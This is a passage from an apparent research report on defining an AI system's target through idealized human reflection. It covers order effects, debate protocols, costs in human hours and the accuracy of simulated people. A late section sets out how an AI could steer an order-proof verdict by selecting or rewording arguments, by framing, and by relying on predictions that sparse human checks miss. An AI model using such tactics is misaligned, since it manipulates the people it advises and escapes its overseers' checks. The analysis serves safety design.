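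The person in the imagined episode might notice that a file that should contain random text contains a sensible question instead. Christiano discusses a similar difficulty in *implementing our considered judgment* and connects it to problems that Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev raised about an earlier definition. If someone flips 100,000 coins and the results spell out a question about scientific method, they may reasonably suspect that their situation isn't what it seems. Christiano's remedy is to draw the practice questions from the kinds of questions the system will really face, so that a meaningful question isn't a surprise.

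### Choosing a successor one day at a time

The 2021 version, in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, does not use the strange environment. Christiano and colleagues assume that an AI can honestly answer simple questions about the futures it is considering, such as whether a person in one of them is safe and has eaten. The present person might trust people in many of these futures, usually their own later selves, to make decisions. The process then works as follows.

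1. The present person compares the people who might exist tomorrow and chooses the one whose decisions they would trust most.
2. The AI predicts whom that person would choose in turn, from among people who might exist later still.
3. The AI repeats this many times, until it reaches a final delegate.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

For example, the AI may be deciding whether to lock a door. If locking it leads to a future in which the person has had dinner, and leaving it open leads to one in which they have missed a meal, the person would probably delegate to the future self who has eaten. They don't need to predict the long-term effects of locking the door. After many such steps, the delegates may understand matters that the first person could not, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value.

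Christiano made the change partly because an AI could be capable enough to gain power and still be unable to reason about the abstract computation in the 2012 version. The people in that computation also lived in such unusual conditions that they might reach different or worse conclusions than real people would. The new version relies on predictions that should be easier. The AI has to predict simple facts about people, and facts about the future that any AI seeking power would have to predict anyway. The delegates in this version live in the real world under the AI's protection, and ideally cannot tell whether they are the people who will actually exist.

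The proposal makes demanding assumptions. The AI must be able to keep people safe and reasonably happy while it acquires resources and influence for them. People must be willing to let it put off the largest questions until their successors have answered them. Both the AI and the delegates must be able to follow reasoning about as complex as the proposal. Christiano and colleagues present the scheme as a rough illustration and expect it to need changes if the AI can predict only probabilities.

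Small errors in choosing delegates can add up. If each step has a 99.9% chance of preserving what matters, and later delegates never correct earlier mistakes, the chance of preserving it through 1,000 steps is about 37%. Christiano and colleagues reply that this risk is nearly unavoidable, because everyone's choices today already affect who will be making choices tomorrow. This is a good defense of the process as a way to live, but a weaker one of it as a definition of the correct answer, because the views people end up with aren't correct just because drift is hard to avoid.

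A delegate can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the person who watched it decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looked wrong on any one day, so each delegate would have approved of the next. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing this future with others that seemed equally good at the start, in which the person saw different advertisements. In almost all of them, the person cares little about paperclips, so the AI can disregard the exceptional case without understanding how the advertisement worked.

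This remedy is another form of averaging, and it can fail when good conditions are rare. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, most of the comparison futures would contain mad people, and the average would favor their conclusions. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the average as a presumption that a good argument can override, such as the argument that one future is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. A designer using this method still has to specify which futures look equally good and which arguments can override the average.

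### People who can reason about the AI

The people in Christiano's 2012 process can use their unlimited computing power to study the AI that is trying to predict them. One participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* worried that this would let the AI influence them. If they plan to set the AI a demanding goal, but first simulate its behavior and find that it would do terrible things under any demanding goal, they may set an easy one instead. The AI would then have influenced their choice through what they learned about its behavior, without sending them a message or tampering with the computation. The participant thought this counted against indirect normativity in general, whatever the people were supposed to produce.

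Another participant replied that the process should take no input from the AI and should output its result blindly, so that the AI can't influence it. The people inside should also avoid running the AI, as they should any other dangerous AI. The AI would still control how well it met the standard those people set, but it wouldn't control the people.

Christiano wanted the people to be able to watch the AI so that they could guide its behavior in detail, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a better system, and this rule would prevent that. The rule may also be hard to enforce, since people with unlimited computers can reason about an AI without running it. It suits a question-answering AI better, because people who are thinking about euthanasia have little need to study the system that will report their conclusion. Such an AI also has less reason to influence them, because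 it gains nothing from one verdict over another. If its reward depends on accuracy, though, it would still benefit if the people were easy to predict.

### People who know that they are hypothetical

Anyone who woke up beside an infinitely powerful computer would soon guess that they were in a thought experiment. Christiano acknowledged in *formalizing value extrapolation* that this might change the person's moral views, especially about whether people in hypothetical situations matter. The person might also resent the work. One participant imagined spending a lifetime in a box to decide whether Brad should be cured of cancer, and thought a prisoner might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could make the surroundings very pleasant. However, this would not hide the fact that the situation was hypothetical.

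The delegates in the 2021 version live ordinary lives, which removes most of the clues. But the final delegate will be busy with their own concerns and may have no opinion about what someone should do today. The AI could predict what a copy of them would say after a briefing in a virtual room, but the copy would know its situation was artificial. Christiano would instead have the AI predict what each delegate wants for their own future. If the AI finds that it could not give them this because it gained too little influence earlier, it considers a different action in the present. The delegates never have to judge a world unlike their own, and they don't know that their wishes are guiding an earlier choice.

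A chain of delegates could also lead into a future so improbable that the AI cannot predict what people there would think. An AI that seeks power needs to understand only the futures that are likely to happen, so it might never learn to predict such people. Christiano proposes choosing delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist, and having the AI reason about them in general terms without trying to predict their answers in detail. But the more ordinary the delegates are, the less likely they are to have the wisdom they were consulted for.

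Regret is harder to deal with. A delegate may become wiser and realize that the AI made a serious mistake years earlier. If they say so, the AI will choose a different action in the present and the delegate's world will never exist, so they may prefer to say that everything is fine. Christiano conceded that it was unclear how to handle this, and thought the problem could be even worse for other approaches in which people evaluate their own world. Delegates might also come to regret how they or their predecessors reflected. Any process can have this second problem, because a person may always decide later that they reflected in the wrong way.

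### Which process to fix

Even if all these difficulties had solutions, the designer would still have to choose a process. In the running example, alphabetical order ends at 0.456, which is a no, and reverse alphabetical order ends at 0.696, which is a yes. Both are fixed computations whose results no AI can alter, and nothing about the person or the arguments favors one over the other.

More time does not help. Suppose the person goes through the whole list repeatedly, always in the same order. If x is their credence before a pass through the list, then

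- a pass in alphabetical order takes x to 0.128x + 0.392;
- a pass in reverse order takes x to 0.128x + 0.632.

After many passes, the first process settles at about 0.45 and the second at about 0.72. The gap of about 0.28 between the two orders never closes. But after three passes in the same order, someone who started certain of yes and someone who started certain of no are only 0.002 apart. After enough reflection, the result therefore depends on how the person reacts to the arguments and on the order the designer chose, but hardly at all on what the person originally thought.

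The answer also depends on where the person stops. Someone who keeps going through the list in alphabetical order will be at about 0.78 after each hearing of A, 0.31 after each hearing of B and 0.45 after each hearing of C, so stopping after A instead of C changes the answer from no to yes.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* similarly argues that the 2012 proposal hides decisions about values inside technical ones. For example, the designers must decide whether to include hunger in the model. Hungry people are often less generous and think less clearly, but knowing hunger may be part of why people care about the suffering of others. The designers must also choose whose brain to use, what surroundings to give it and how long to run the simulation. People have thousands of years of experience with moral questions, but nobody has reliable intuitions about how long a simulated philosopher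 should think. The essay allows that the philosopher's views might eventually become stable, but points out that this may depend on the designers' other choices.

The choice of process would matter much less if all reasonable processes gave the same result. They may do so for some questions, and idealized selves who disagree about the best answer may still reject some of the same answers. But on contested questions, a designer needs some other reason to prefer one process.

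### Neutral grounds

The designer might look for a process that anyone could accept, whatever their values. The best candidate is full information. Someone who drinks petrol because they think it is gin has made a mistake by their own standards, and knowing the facts would correct it. A person who already knew everything relevant seems to have nothing more to learn from the world about what to value.

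Full information corrects mistakes about how to get what one wants, but it doesn't settle conflicts among those wants. Someone torn between loyalty to a friend and fairness to strangers may remain just as torn after learning every fact about the case. The order in which they learn the facts may also affect what they come to care about. A mind that could hold all the facts would have to be so much larger than any human mind that its relation to the original person is unclear. Similarly, few people would decide whether to put down a sick dog by asking what the dog would want if it were vastly intelligent and knew everything.

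Adding more conditions requires value judgments. A designer might require the idealized person to be calm, empathetic and imaginative, but someone else could reasonably say that people see injustice most clearly when they are angry. Borrowing standards from science doesn't avoid the problem. Scientists favor simple theories partly because simple theories have tended to be accurate. If there is no independent fact about what a person should value, a preference for simplicity can't be justified that way in ethics.

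Insight is also hard to distinguish from corruption on neutral grounds. A novel might contain no false statements or bad arguments and still turn nearly everyone who reads it into an egoist. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it would say that it had given them insight. Knowing all the facts about the novel's effects doesn't settle whether an ideal process of reflection includes it, because that is a question about values.

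### The person's present attitudes

If neutral grounds are not enough, the designer can ask which process the person already trusts. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition partly does this by referring to what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. This approach respects the person's own standards, and no outsider has to decide what counts as good reflection.

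But people may have no settled view about how to reflect. Someone might want to give more weight to principles or to feelings about particular cases depending on what they have just read. If they can't decide between alphabetical and reverse order, the AI can't resolve this by using "their" process. That would be like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to settle the matter by a vote.

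This approach also gives some of a person's attitudes authority over the rest. Suppose someone wants a rival to suffer and also wishes they didn't want this. Most people would expect an idealized version of this person to lose the cruel desire and keep the wish, but an attitude doesn't automatically deserve more authority because it is about another attitude. Nor does a preference for consistency, since a person may value consistency and still care more about one of the commitments it would require them to give up.

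Finally, people can be wrong about how to reflect. Someone may endorse a method and then find that it would make them stop caring about their children. They could reasonably conclude that the method is bad, but that conclusion can't be right if their earlier endorsement already made the method's results correct. Some people also favor methods that would shield their beliefs from any new evidence. Saying that they would reject such methods if they understood more appeals to attitudes they don't yet have.

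### The attitudes of an idealized self

The designer could instead use the process that the person would choose after idealization. But some process must first produce the idealized person, and if that process is the one they would choose, the definition is circular.

A circular definition can still exclude some processes. Let P(s) be the process that the person would recommend after going through process s. A designer could reject any process for which P(s) ≠ s, meaning that the person would recommend a different process after going through it. This would rule out a course of reflection that nearly everyone regretted afterward.

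Too many processes pass the test of being endorsed by the people who go through them. Someone who has spent ten years in a monastery may recommend monastic life as the best way to discover what matters, and someone who has spent ten years in a debating society may recommend debate. Both processes pass, although they may lead to opposite conclusions. Brainwashing can pass too. If a process makes people care only about paperclips, they will be glad they went through it, because they now judge it by that one concern. Such endorsement shows that a process is consistent with its results, but not that either has much to do with what the person cared about at the start.

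### Checks without end

A cautious designer might start by having ten copies of the person think about a question for a thousand years, and count a step in their reasoning only if ten more copies had examined it for another thousand years and approved it. But a hundred copies might catch something that ten had missed, and the checkers might make mistakes that someone else should check. For any process the designer names, there seems to be a slightly better one.

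The designer could stop when further checks were no longer worth the effort. This is reasonable when people are looking for a fact that exists independently of their method, because a limited search can still get close to it. Here, however, the process is supposed to determine the correct answer. If the designer stops at ten copies and a hundred would have reached a different answer, the ten copies' answer is correct by definition, even though the designer chose ten only to save effort.

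One could define the answer as the verdict that longer and longer chains of checks eventually settle on. This works only if the chains settle. In the running example, they never would if each new checker presented the strongest argument against the current verdict, because A and B would keep overturning each other. Even when the chains settle, the designer has chosen which kind of check to repeat, and another kind might settle on a different verdict.

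### Choosing without a further standard

Someone has to choose the process of reflection, because people have no complete list of values stored in the brain for an ideal process to read and apply. Their desires, habits, principles and loyalties conflict, and reflection partly creates the values it seems to uncover. On this view, choosing how to reflect is also choosing what kind of person to become, and an idealized self can make that choice for someone only if that person first decides to give it authority.

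Idealized selves can still be useful as advisers. A person may learn a great deal from hearing that most versions of them who studied a question for a year regretted their present view. They can give more weight to versions that reflected in ways they admire, and less to those whose thinking is too strange for them to follow. They may also refuse the advice. Someone who learned that every process of reflection would eventually make them cruel could treat this as a warning about reflection rather than as proof that cruelty was right for them.

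An AI could support this by saying in its reports which process it used. It might tell the person in the running example that they would conclude no after hearing the arguments in alphabetical order and yes after hearing them in reverse. Both statements are true, and the person can decide how much each matters. This avoids falsely implying that there is a single verdict, but it leaves the person without the answer they asked for, and their choice between the two reports may depend on how the AI presents them.

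A designer who must train an AI to give one answer has to choose a process of reflection for everyone in advance. Some choices of this kind are harmless, such as whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone does the same. But choosing alphabetical order over its reverse determines the answer. The designer can at least choose before knowing which answer each process would give, as researchers do when they commit to a method of analysis before seeing their data. This makes it harder to pick a process for its result, but it doesn't give the person any more reason to accept that result as their own.

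### The same choice in the other methods

The designer most obviously has to choose when fixing a single path, but the other methods require choices too. Each can give different results for the running example, depending on how the designer sets it up.

| Method | What the designer must choose | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | all six orders, or only those with A before B | 0.552 (yes) or 0.376 (no) |
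| Unanimity rule | all six orders, only those with A before B, or only those with B before A | undetermined, no or yes |
| Survival of every counter-argument | whether people can hear an argument more than once | no stable verdict, or two incompatible ones |
| Debate with one turn each | whether the advocate for no or for yes speaks last | 0.32 (no) or 0.68 (yes) |
| One fixed process | alphabetical order or its reverse | 0.456 (no) or 0.696 (yes) |

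Averaging over all six orders is easier to defend than using alphabetical order, because it treats A and B alike, while alphabetical order gives B the advantage of coming later. A person might accept this reason without knowing which answer the average favored. But someone still has to write the list of arguments and decide which ones are replies.

Combining the methods would also require choices. A designer who averaged the results of all five would have to decide how much weight to give each and what number to enter for "undetermined".

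## The cost of computing or learning each target

An AI can report a method's result only if someone computes it or the AI learns to predict it. Applying the method takes human time for every question, whereas teaching an AI to predict its results takes human time mainly during training. After that, the AI can answer new questions with only occasional human checks. A method can therefore take too much human time to apply to a single question and still take little to teach to an AI.

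### Learning an average from single runs

Suppose a designer collects many questions and, for each one, has one person hear the arguments in one random order and give a final credence. The AI sees the question and the arguments but not the order, and outputs a number f(q). Training penalizes it by the squared difference between f(q) and the person's credence. The expected penalty on question q is

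E[(f(q) − V(q, s))²] = (f(q) − T(q))² + Var V(q, s),

where T(q) is the order average and the last term is the variance of the credence across orders. The AI can't reduce the variance, so the best it can do is report T(q). It learns the average even though nobody runs the same question twice.

In the running example, the six final credences have a mean of 0.552 and a variance of 0.033. An AI that reports 0.552 has an expected penalty of 0.033, while one that reports 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.036. This difference is small compared with the noise, so the AI needs many training questions with enough in common for it to generalize. If it only memorized its training data, it would repeat one noisy credence for each question. The arguments must also be presented in random order. If the people who collect the data usually put the strongest argument last, the AI learns to predict the credences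 that result from that ordering. And if a different person answers each question, the AI learns an average over everyone it can't tell apart.

The choice of penalty also determines which target the AI learns, even if an engineer makes that choice for convenience. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, the AI would learn the median, which in the example is any number from 0.456 to 0.696, so it could answer yes or no. If people report only a yes or a no, an AI trained with squared error learns the share of orders that end in yes, which is one half in the example.

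A designer can estimate how far the trained AI is from the order average with two runs per question instead of hundreds. Two people similar enough to stand in for each other hear the arguments in independently drawn orders and finish at credences v₁ and v₂. Because the noise in the two runs is independent and cancels out, the product (f(q) − v₁)(f(q) − v₂) equals, on average, (f(q) − T(q))², the squared gap between the AI's answer f(q) and the order average T(q). The designer then averages the product over several hundred questions to estimate the mean squared gap.

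### Targets that single runs do not teach

The unanimity rule needs several runs on the same question. Suppose there are ten procedures and a group of questions that the AI can't tell apart. In one world, all ten procedures end in yes on half the questions and in no on the other half. In another, every question splits the procedures five to five. If each question gets one run with a random procedure, half the runs end in yes in both worlds. But the AI should always report a verdict in the first world and "undetermined" in the second. A second run on each question with a different procedure would distinguish the two worlds, because the two runs would always agree in the first and would disagree more than half the time in the second.

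A designer could instead use single runs to train the AI to predict each procedure's verdict separately, and then compare the ten predictions. But if each prediction is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right for only about 60% of questions, so the AI would often report disagreement where there was none.

Market making needs only one human verdict per training run. That verdict trains the AI to predict the verdict the process ends with, but a single run can't establish that another argument wouldn't have changed the person's mind.

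No one has run a century of idealized reflection. Christiano replies that the AI can reason about the result without running the process, but training then has no examples of correct answers to reward. A designer could collect people's views after two hours and after two weeks of reflection and hope that the AI extrapolates correctly. If it predicted both well but was wrong about the fiftieth year, the designer could not detect the mistake from the data.

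### A budget in human hours

The table below compares four uses of human time for a question that takes two hours to deliberate about. It assumes that every run uses a new person and that each of the ten procedures also takes two hours. It leaves out recruitment, organization and computing. The figure for debate uses the format from Carro and colleagues (2026), in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. A judge can read 600 words in about three minutes, and the table allows 15 minutes for reading, thinking and answering. The last column assumes a training set of 10,000 questions, which is a round number and not an estimate of how many an AI would need.

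| Method | Hours for one question | Hours for 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One run in a random order | 2 | 20,000 |
| 738 sampled orders | 1,476 | 14,760,000 |
| Ten procedures, one run each | 20 | 200,000 |
| One short debate | 0.25 | 2,500 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 20,000 hours is a year's work for ten people, and 14.76 million hours is a year's work for 7,380. The 738 runs are the earlier worst-case number for an error of at most 0.05. With the spread in the running example, about 50 runs would be enough, but a designer wouldn't know the spread in advance. For training, it would usually make more sense to do one run on each of 738 questions. The designer wouldn't get a precise average for any question, but the AI would learn from far more varied material.

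Debate is the cheapest method in the table partly because the judge reads 600 words instead of deliberating for two hours. A judge who spent two hours thinking about the debate would cost as much as any other run. Holding the debate in both speaking orders with separate judges would double the cost.

### How many judgments a debate needs

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, in total across the input and the debaters' statements, to decide correctly whenever the honest side plays well.

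The judge needs to read only a few bits because one debater can do the whole calculation and the other can point to a mistake in it. Suppose the answer takes a million elementary steps, each combining two earlier bits into a new one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, and three more for that step's result and its two inputs. The judge then checks that step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, so Bob can always name one. For a calculation of m steps, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, so doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

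The same method works when a judge would normally need a long calculation to evaluate a debate. Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can challenge one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for inputs of n bits, judges who read a number of bits proportional to log n can settle every problem that efficient debates can settle. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits, and letting the judge choose at random which bits to read saves at most a few. For an input of a million bits, reading about 20 bits is enough.

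Most of these 20 queries, however, only read off the location of the disputed step and don't call for a considered human judgment. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a known rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate would need if some of them were about human values.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, study debaters with limited computing power, who may not know where a flaw is. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to break down further. Suppose Alice claims, as in the earlier example, that two-thirds of studies support a drug. If most in fact do not, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misreported study by picking at random from those she counts as favorable. If she had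 claimed only 50 favorable studies out of 99, a single error could reverse her conclusion, and Bob would win by pointing this out.

Li and colleagues show that Bob can choose subclaims in a similar way for other kinds of argument. If his chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ at each level, his chance of having picked a false one at every level is at least 1/ρᵈ after d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, and he needs 191 attempts to have a 95% chance of reaching a flaw. If Alice gave 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 attempts. But the number Bob needs grows quickly with depth, to about 12,300 at six levels. If a person spent five minutes on the last subclaim in each attempt, three levels would take 16 hours and six would take about 1,000. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information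 about human judgment comes from asking for verdicts.

People may not have to answer all those queries. In the model of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debaters use what they already know to predict what a person would say, and human raters answer only the judge's queries, so training requires only as many human answers as the judge makes queries. Bob can search thousands of Alice's subclaims himself and bring only the flawed one to a person. If he wrongly calls a subclaim flawed, the person can correct him. But if he wrongly predicts that people would accept a false subclaim, he never raises it and the error goes undetected.

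### How well simulations predict people's answers

Every method in the budget would be cheap if simulated people could replace real ones. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each, then gave the transcripts to a language model and told it to answer as those people would. The participants received $60 for the interview and a first round of surveys and experiments. Creating a simulation therefore takes roughly as much of a person's time as one two-hour run, but the designer can then present the arguments to it in any number of orders.

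In the original 2024 results, the simulations were 85% as accurate on a general social survey as people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later. In a revised analysis, a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched 72.8% of answers when given both the interviews and other survey responses. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, while a simulation given only demographic details matched 60.4%. Always giving the sample's most common answer matched 59.3%, which means much of the apparent accuracy requires no knowledge of the individual. The interviews and surveys did not help predict choices in economic games.

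Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on the participants and their simulations. Even the best-informed simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. The experiments tested questions such as how a person's perceived intent affects blame, not the effect of argument order, but simulations that exaggerate the effect of changing a scenario may also exaggerate the effect of changing the order.

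In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested simulations on a wider range of new questions. They built a "digital twin" of each person from that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. The average correlation between a person's response and their twin's was only 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the twins scored 0.748, the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

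Results are better when the new questions resemble the old ones. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins from existing survey data and reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59 on questions they had held back. But predicting another survey answer is much easier than predicting what someone will think after hearing an argument.

### Do simulations change their minds as people do?

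Peng and colleagues tested this directly in one of their studies. They asked 1,001 people to rate their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100, write an argument for the opposite view, and rate it again. On average, the people moved 6.17 points toward the opposite view and their twins moved 2.80. The twins also varied far less, with a standard deviation of 2.43 points, compared with 14.80 for the people. The instructions for the two groups differed slightly, which may explain part of the gap.

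A smaller result from the same study may matter more for order effects. People with extreme views changed their minds slightly less than people with moderate views, but the opposite was true of the twins. In the running example, order matters only because an argument's effect depends on what the person believes when they hear it. A simulation that gets this dependence backwards could correctly predict how far one argument moves people on average but still be wrong about the effect of a second argument after it.

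The 2026 studies mostly found the same weakness, though not always in the same direction. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit replies that change their mind. The study paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post, and eight language models judged separately whether each reply would work. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some rejected too many arguments and others accepted too many. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models' only information about the posters was what they had written, so simulations based on long interviews might do better.

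In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 participants each read three messages from peers. Each participant had a simulated counterpart with the same starting opinion and personal details. The people's opinions changed little overall, but the models had difficulty reproducing the changes. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that simulated participants yielded to others' opinions more easily than real participants did. Groups of simulated people in *DEBATE* (2025) also converged more than the human groups they simulated. Further training on human discussions reduced this, but did not remove the differences in how opinions changed. Since Peng and colleagues' twins changed their opinions too little and these simulated people changed theirs too much, a designer can't fix the problem by scaling every predicted change up or down.

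In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) checked whether simulated citizens were responding to the arguments. In groups of six, 35% to 50% of them changed sides over three rounds of discussion. When the exercise was repeated without letting participants see what the others had said, the groups ended up with nearly the same division of opinion in five of the six models tested. A one-line reminder of each participant's original position sharply reduced the changes.

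The simulated groups also tended to finish in similar places whether they had started unanimous or evenly divided. This convergence probably reflects the model's own leanings rather than a verdict independent of the path. The final opinions usually matched the side that most of the simulated citizens had favored in a survey beforehand, and on five of seven questions the actual population's views lay outside the range where the groups finished. Jang and colleagues also simulated 498 people from a real 2017 deliberation in South Korea about two nuclear reactors, using the participants' survey responses. The simulations reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

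Evidence about order is much thinner. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared eight models with 843 Americans who rated their support for affordable housing on a four-point scale. Moving a project closer to home reduced homeowners' support by 0.285 points more than renters'. The best model put this difference at 0.242, but its estimate shifted by 0.367 depending on whether the nearby or the distant project came first, which is more than the effect it was supposed to reproduce. The corresponding shift among people did not differ reliably from zero, although Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether the shift differed between people and models.

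This concerns the order of questions. None of these studies tested whether simulated people respond to the order of opposing arguments as real people do. A designer could have 500 people hear argument A before argument B and another 500 hear B first, then compare the difference between the two groups' verdicts with the difference between their simulations' verdicts. At two hours per person, this would take 2,000 hours for one question, and it would check only the average effect of order, not the effect on any one person. Until someone runs such tests, a simulation that samples 738 orders will give a precise estimate of the simulated person's verdicts, which may have little to do with the real person's.

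### When the AI supplies its own evidence

Simulation is circular if the AI being trained also plays the people whose verdicts it has to predict. Suppose a person's order average is 0.40, but the AI's simulation of them averages 0.60. Training rewards the AI for reporting 0.60, so its measured error falls to zero while its real error stays at 0.20. Sampling more orders gives a more precise estimate of the simulated average but doesn't bring it closer to 0.40. If training also changes the simulation, the measured error can fall because the simulated people become more predictable, without the AI learning anything about real people.

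Using a separate copy of the model prevents training from changing the simulation, but the copy keeps the original mistakes. A model from another company may not help much either, since Chen and colleagues found that different models' answers agreed much more with one another than with people's. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. But when Park and colleagues gave simulations the most information, the answers agreed with the real person's 73% of the time and with a generic simulation's 64% of the time. Detailed information can therefore move a simulation's answers away from the model's defaults, at least on survey questions.

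The same problem arises if an AI replaces the human judge in a debate. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, debate made human judges more accurate, but its effect on AI judges depended on the model. Among judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues take the mixed results as a warning against fully automated training.

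A designer can use real human verdicts to check and correct the simulated ones, and may not need very many. For instance, the AI could simulate runs on 10,000 questions while real people deliberate on a random 500 of them, which would take 1,000 hours. If the real credences average 0.08 below the simulated ones, the designer can lower all the predictions by 0.08. This corrects a consistent bias, but not predictions that are too high on some questions and too low on others. To correct those, the AI has to learn from the individual human verdicts. Neither correction is possible for a century of idealized reflection, because there are no real verdicts to compare with the simulated ones.

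## How an order-proof verdict can still be steered

An AI can still steer a verdict that doesn't depend on the order of the evidence, because it may be able to decide what evidence there is. In a well-known example from economics, this is enough to double the number of defendants whom a perfectly rational judge convicts.

### A judge who makes no mistakes

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially think the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts at 50% or higher. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result truthfully. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why, and updates by Bayes'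 rule.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation revealed the whole truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
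|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

A result that points to guilt raises the judge's credence to 30/60, or 50%, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. The investigation helps only the prosecutor, because the judge's verdicts are right in 70 of the 100 cases, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

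Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this because it requires only that the judge's credences average out to the starting one, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). With a starting credence p and a threshold t above it, the highest possible chance of conviction is therefore p/t. If this judge required a credence of 90%, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most a third of cases. A stricter threshold would thus protect the innocent even though the judge's reasoning is already perfect and can't be improved.

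The order of the evidence makes no difference to a Bayesian judge, so averaging verdicts over different orders, or requiring them to agree, would leave all 60 convictions in place. A defense lawyer who could request further tests would bring the number back to 30, as Ravindran and Cui's work on rival advocates would suggest, but a person who consults a single AI has no opposing advocate.

### What the AI can still choose

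Each method in this report removes some ways of steering and leaves others.

| Method | What no longer helps the AI | What it may still control |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over orders | rearranging the list | which arguments are on the list, their wording and their number |
| Unanimity rule | finding one favorable procedure | the material that all the procedures share |
| Survival of every counter-argument | leaving a known objection unanswered | which objections anyone finds, and which of the person's errors an argument exploits |
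| Debate | omitting facts that a rival would mention | the wording of its own case, and anything neither side raises |
| One fixed process | changing the person before asking | a prediction that nobody can check |

Selection is the most powerful of these in the running example. Leaving out B turns the split between orders into a unanimous yes, as before, and leaving out A gives a unanimous no, with final credences of 0.36 and 0.24. A careful person who tried both orders would get the same verdict each time and might therefore trust it more.

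The AI can also get a unanimous yes without leaving anything out. Suppose it words B more weakly, so that B removes 40% of the person's credence instead of 60%. All six orders now end in yes, though the lowest final credence is only 0.504. Adding a second full-strength copy of B turns the average from a yes into a no.

The AI can also choose how to frame the question. If the average credence is 0.552, it can truthfully tell someone either "You would think it more likely than not that the policy is justified" or "You would not be convinced that the policy is justified." Both reports are based on the same number, but they may lead the person to act differently.

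Finally, the AI may report a verdict that nobody compares with a real one. Suppose its answers are badly off on 10 questions out of 10,000, and the designer has real people deliberate on a random 500. That sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Even if the sample includes one, a single person's final credence in the running example typically differs from the average by about 0.18, so comparing the AI's answer with one person's wouldn't reveal an error of 0.1.

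### Telling insight from manipulation

Suppose an argument convinces a person no matter what they heard before it, and no later objection changes their mind. It passes every test for order effects, but it could be an excellent argument or an effective trick. On a factual question, someone can check the conclusion. A speaker who convinces an audience that two and two make five has misled them, however stable the belief is. On a question of value, there may be nothing to check the conclusion against.

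A designer could instead ask whether the same method would have worked for any conclusion. If an AI can use flattery or exhaustion to convince people of a view and equally of its opposite, its success is no evidence for either. The designer can test this by having the AI argue for opposite conclusions before two similar groups. But the test may reject too much. People who love their home town would probably have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and few would say they were manipulated into loving it.

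The test also accepts some suspect influences, because an influence can be suspect even if it works for only one conclusion. Suppose a machine produces intense bliss, and nearly everyone who uses it comes to think that time in the machine is the best thing in life. The machine passes the test because it could not have persuaded them that, say, gardening is best. Yet someone might condemn the change beforehand and endorse it afterward, as with the novel that turns its readers into egoists. The machine works by stimulating the brain's reward system, but that doesn't settle whether its influence is suspect, since good food and romantic love stimulate it too.

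Testing in different orders cannot show whether the earlier view or the later one deserves more trust. But researchers can measure how far an AI can shift people's views.

### How far AI systems move people

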